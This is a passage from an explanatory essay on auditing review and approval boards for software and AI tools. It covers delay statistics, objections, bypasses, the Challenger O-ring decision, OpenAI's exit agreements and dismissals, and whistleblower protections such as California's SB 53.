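The auditor lists every proposal from a fixed period, such as a year, and follows them for another year. Part of the list should come from purchasing records and software inventories, because the board's agendas include only proposals that reached it. The auditor measures delay from the date a sponsor asks for a review or, for a tool already in use, the date the rules first required one. In San Diego, more tools were waiting in city departments than at the advisory board, so the board's records would have missed most of the delay.

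The auditor then records these figures:

1. The median time to decision, and the time that the slowest tenth of cases exceeded. Both should include cases that are still pending.
2. The number of objections each member made. Thirty from one member may mean obstruction, or that only one member reads the files.
3. The share of objections that the board or an appeal panel upheld, and the share that ended because the sponsor changed the proposal. As with US contract protests, the first figure alone would make many useful objections look like failures.
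4. Bypasses, which the auditor finds by comparing approvals with the software that staff actually use.
5. Serious harms or faults that came to light within a fixed time after approval.

When a fault appears, the auditor also needs to check whether the system had drifted from its approved role, which Erpenbach warns can happen. If it had, the fault belongs under bypasses and is weak evidence of how well the board judged the original proposal.

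### Why pending cases matter

Suppose a board received ten proposals on 1 January and an auditor looks at them 180 days later. Six took 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 days, and four are still pending. The median for the finished cases is 22.5 days, and the slowest took 40 days. The median for all ten is 35 days, and four have waited 180 days.

Leaving pending cases out of a board's average delay hides the worst delays, because slow cases are the most likely to be pending. It also rewards the board for ignoring hard cases, since the average rises only when the board decides them.

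When proposals arrive throughout the year, the auditor can't yet tell whether the board will be slow to decide the most recent ones. The auditor can wait, or use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Days are counted from each proposal's arrival. For each day, the auditor takes the cases still open and under observation and calculates the fraction the board decided that day. If there are 20 such cases on day 30 and the board decides 2 of them, the estimated share still open falls by a tenth. Multiplying together the fractions left open each day gives the estimated share still open after any number of days. Recent cases count only for the days the auditor has observed.

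### Two boards with the same median

The figures in this example are invented. Two five-member hospital boards each received 40 proposals in a year, and an auditor examined the proposals a year later.

| | Northern board | Southern board |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to decision | 30 days | 30 days |
| Slowest tenth took more than | 210 days | 45 days |
| Still pending | 3 | 0 |
| Objections | 36, including 30 from one member | 0 |
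| Objections upheld | 2 | None to uphold |
| Objections settled by a change | 3 | None to settle |
| Bypasses found | 4 | 0 |
| Serious faults within three months of approval | 1 in 35 approvals | 5 in 40 approvals |

The median doesn't show the Northern board's problem because all 36 objections concerned only 12 proposals. The 28 proposals without objections typically went through in under a month, so a lack of meeting time isn't the main cause of the delay. Three objections are still open. Of the 33 that have ended, only 5 led to a refusal or a change, and the auditor finds that 21 of the 28 unsuccessful objections repeated a point the board had already answered. The member who made most of them may be sincere, but it is too easy to repeat an objection. The four bypasses may have happened because departments gave up waiting.

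The Southern board looks better on every measure of speed. Its members may have raised no objections because they saw nothing wrong, or because they kept their doubts to themselves. To find out which, the auditor has to read their notes and interview them privately. If members had written down doubts about four of the five faulty systems before voting, the price of objecting is probably too high. If nobody had noticed any faults, lowering the price would change little, and the board needs better test data or members with different expertise.

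### Signs of each fault, and repairs

| Fault | Signs | Repair | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price too low | Many objections, few of which change anything, and the same points coming back | Require new evidence for a second objection | A member who explained a real danger badly the first time may lose the chance to try again |
| Price too high | Few objections, and doubts that appear only in private notes or after someone leaves | Pay for analysis, protect objectors and collect written views before discussion | More weak objections and longer meetings |
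| Wrong default | Cases that often end without a vote, usually in favour of the side that missed meetings or asked for more time | Change the default for that level of risk, or pass overdue cases to a named deputy | The other side may start stalling, or the deputy may become the real decision-maker |
| Too little capacity | Undisputed cases that wait almost as long as disputed ones | Add meeting time or take low-risk cases off the agenda | Some risky cases end up in the low-risk group |
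| Bypass | Systems in use without an approval, or a sudden rise in "urgent" releases | Let only someone outside the product team unlock access, after seeing the approval | Real emergencies take longer |

The Northern board could adopt the new-evidence rule but let a colleague revive an old point by supporting it. That would preserve a badly explained warning as long as one other member understood it.

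Making objections easier at the Southern board might delay reviews less than its managers fear. If members began objecting to a quarter of the 40 proposals, and each objection led to one 14-day stay, the average review would lengthen by at most 3.5 days, although the board should watch for a queue.

Bypasses are hard to count because people hide them. A hospital could give departments a month to declare unapproved tools without punishment. This lets some people off for breaking the rules, but it produces a much better list than threatening punishment would.

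### How Thiokol's engineers lost their objection

An objection can be very hard to make even when it is free under the rules. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to delay the next morning's launch of Challenger because they feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints quickly enough. Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F.

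Thiokol effectively had a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but wouldn't recommend launching over the company's objection. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how Thiokol came to withdraw that objection. On a conference call that evening, someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the danger. He couldn't, and he had been trying to get the relevant data since October. Hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F, so the link between temperature and leaks wasn't clear.

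Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. A senior executive, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers decided to recommend launching, although Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against it. When NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

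Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof had reversed that night. Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but now felt it had to prove that they weren't. In terms of the price formula, no amount of preparation could have made the case, because the proof didn't exist. Thiokol also had a commercial reason to give way, and the Presidential Commission concluded that its managers had done so "to accommodate a major customer".

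Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful ones, and that the rule might prevent launches until April. Stopping for every doubt that nobody can quantify would indeed ground many safe flights. But Thiokol had at first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, a small delay compared with the possible loss of a crew.

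An auditor who read only the signed paperwork would have found a recommendation to launch and no objection. Nobody had told the top officials responsible for the launch about the dispute. They also didn't know that Mulloy had waived, six times in a row, a launch restriction that NASA had imposed on the boosters after finding O-ring damage. An audit should therefore count waivers and record what changed the objector's mind each time an objection is withdrawn.

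On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it couldn't assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA's managers didn't take this as an objection. The Presidential Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also thought NASA appeared to be asking Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe. The ice didn't cause the accident, but a form that made each reviewer answer yes or no would have removed the ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

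### OpenAI's exit agreements and dismissals

People who leave a company can often speak more freely, unless the company can penalise them for it. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's reporting that even admitting the agreement existed violated it. People who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

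Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and apologised for a provision he claimed not to have known about. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents showed Altman and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. In May 2024 the company promised not to cancel vested equity and released most former staff from the ban on criticism. It kept the ban where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

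If OpenAI never carried out the threat, an auditor who counted only penalties would have concluded that speaking out cost nothing. But someone who thought they had a 5% chance of losing $2 million faced an expected loss of $100,000. Auditors therefore need to read employment and exit contracts as well as the board's charter.

Dismissals are harder to interpret. In October 2026, three former OpenAI employees said the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that they said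 the dismissals would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, since colleagues who can't see the evidence may think the three were fired for speaking up.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, bans some of these burdens on objectors. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with the power to deal with it.

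The law, as published on FindLaw, also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. An auditor could use those records to check whether anyone acts on concerns. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

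A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The incident must also have one of certain causes, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping control. This part of the law doesn't protect an engineer who expects a model to injure 20 people. Other Californian rules protect any employee who reports a breach of the law, including SB 53, but many dangers from AI aren't illegal.

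LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps. The law leaves out contractors, who often test frontier models, and it's unclear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although the employee can also sue for damages. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that early drafts covered contractors.

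New York's whistleblower law is broader. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and dangers to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, with the option to remain anonymous, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger, with no 50-victim threshold. It was still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it.

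Even a protected report doesn't delay a release, so it works like an advisory objection. LawAI also doubts that California's attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. SB 53 doesn't protect the hospital's patient representative, because she doesn't work for a frontier developer, so her protection has to come from the board's charter.

### What an audit can't show

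Most boards decide too few cases for an audit to measure how well they catch faults. The Southern board approved five faulty systems and the Northern board one, but this difference could be due to chance. If every approval had been equally likely to turn out faulty, the Southern board would still have approved at least five of the six faulty systems about 13% of the time.

The records may also be secret, or may never have existed. A company could let an auditor read them in confidence and publish only totals, but if there were only two objections in a year, colleagues could probably guess who made them. Combining several years would protect the objectors better but would delay warnings.

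An audit also can't show what would have happened under another rule. A model that the board refused is never used at that hospital, so false stops are harder to find than false passes. The auditor can sometimes check how the same product performed at a hospital that accepted it. Proposals that vendors never submitted because they expected an objection leave even less evidence.

A hospital group can learn more by changing its rules in stages. Suppose it has 12 hospitals and introduces a two-objector rule at three of them each quarter, in random order. During the first three quarters, some hospitals have the new rule and others don't. If a new generation of models doubles objections everywhere in spring, the comparison between the two groups still works. In a before-and-after study, the effects of the two changes would be mixed together. Golub's estimate for 1979 may have the same problem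 because of Thatcher's arrival. However, the last hospitals have to wait for a rule that may be better, and staff who move between hospitals may carry habits with them.

Random assignment gives a clearer comparison. The group could randomly assign each low-risk proposal to a panel that uses the old rule or one that uses the new rule. For dangerous systems, it would be safer to keep the normal review for all and randomly choose some for an extra check.

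Even with random assignment, measuring rare harms takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious faults from 10% of approvals to 5%, at the usual level of statistical significance, the group would need about 870 approvals. One board with 40 approvals a year would take almost 22 years to reach that number. Changes in delay usually show up much sooner, because every case has a duration but only a few have a serious fault. A board that relies on its audit may therefore find ways to speed up long before it can tell whether they have made its decisions less safe.

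A small board can get some evidence sooner by testing itself. Someone outside the board could occasionally submit a realistic proposal with a known fault, such as an X-ray model whose test results leave out patients over eighty, and cancel it before anyone uses it. If nobody objects, the auditor can ask the members the next day whether they missed the fault or saw it and kept quiet.
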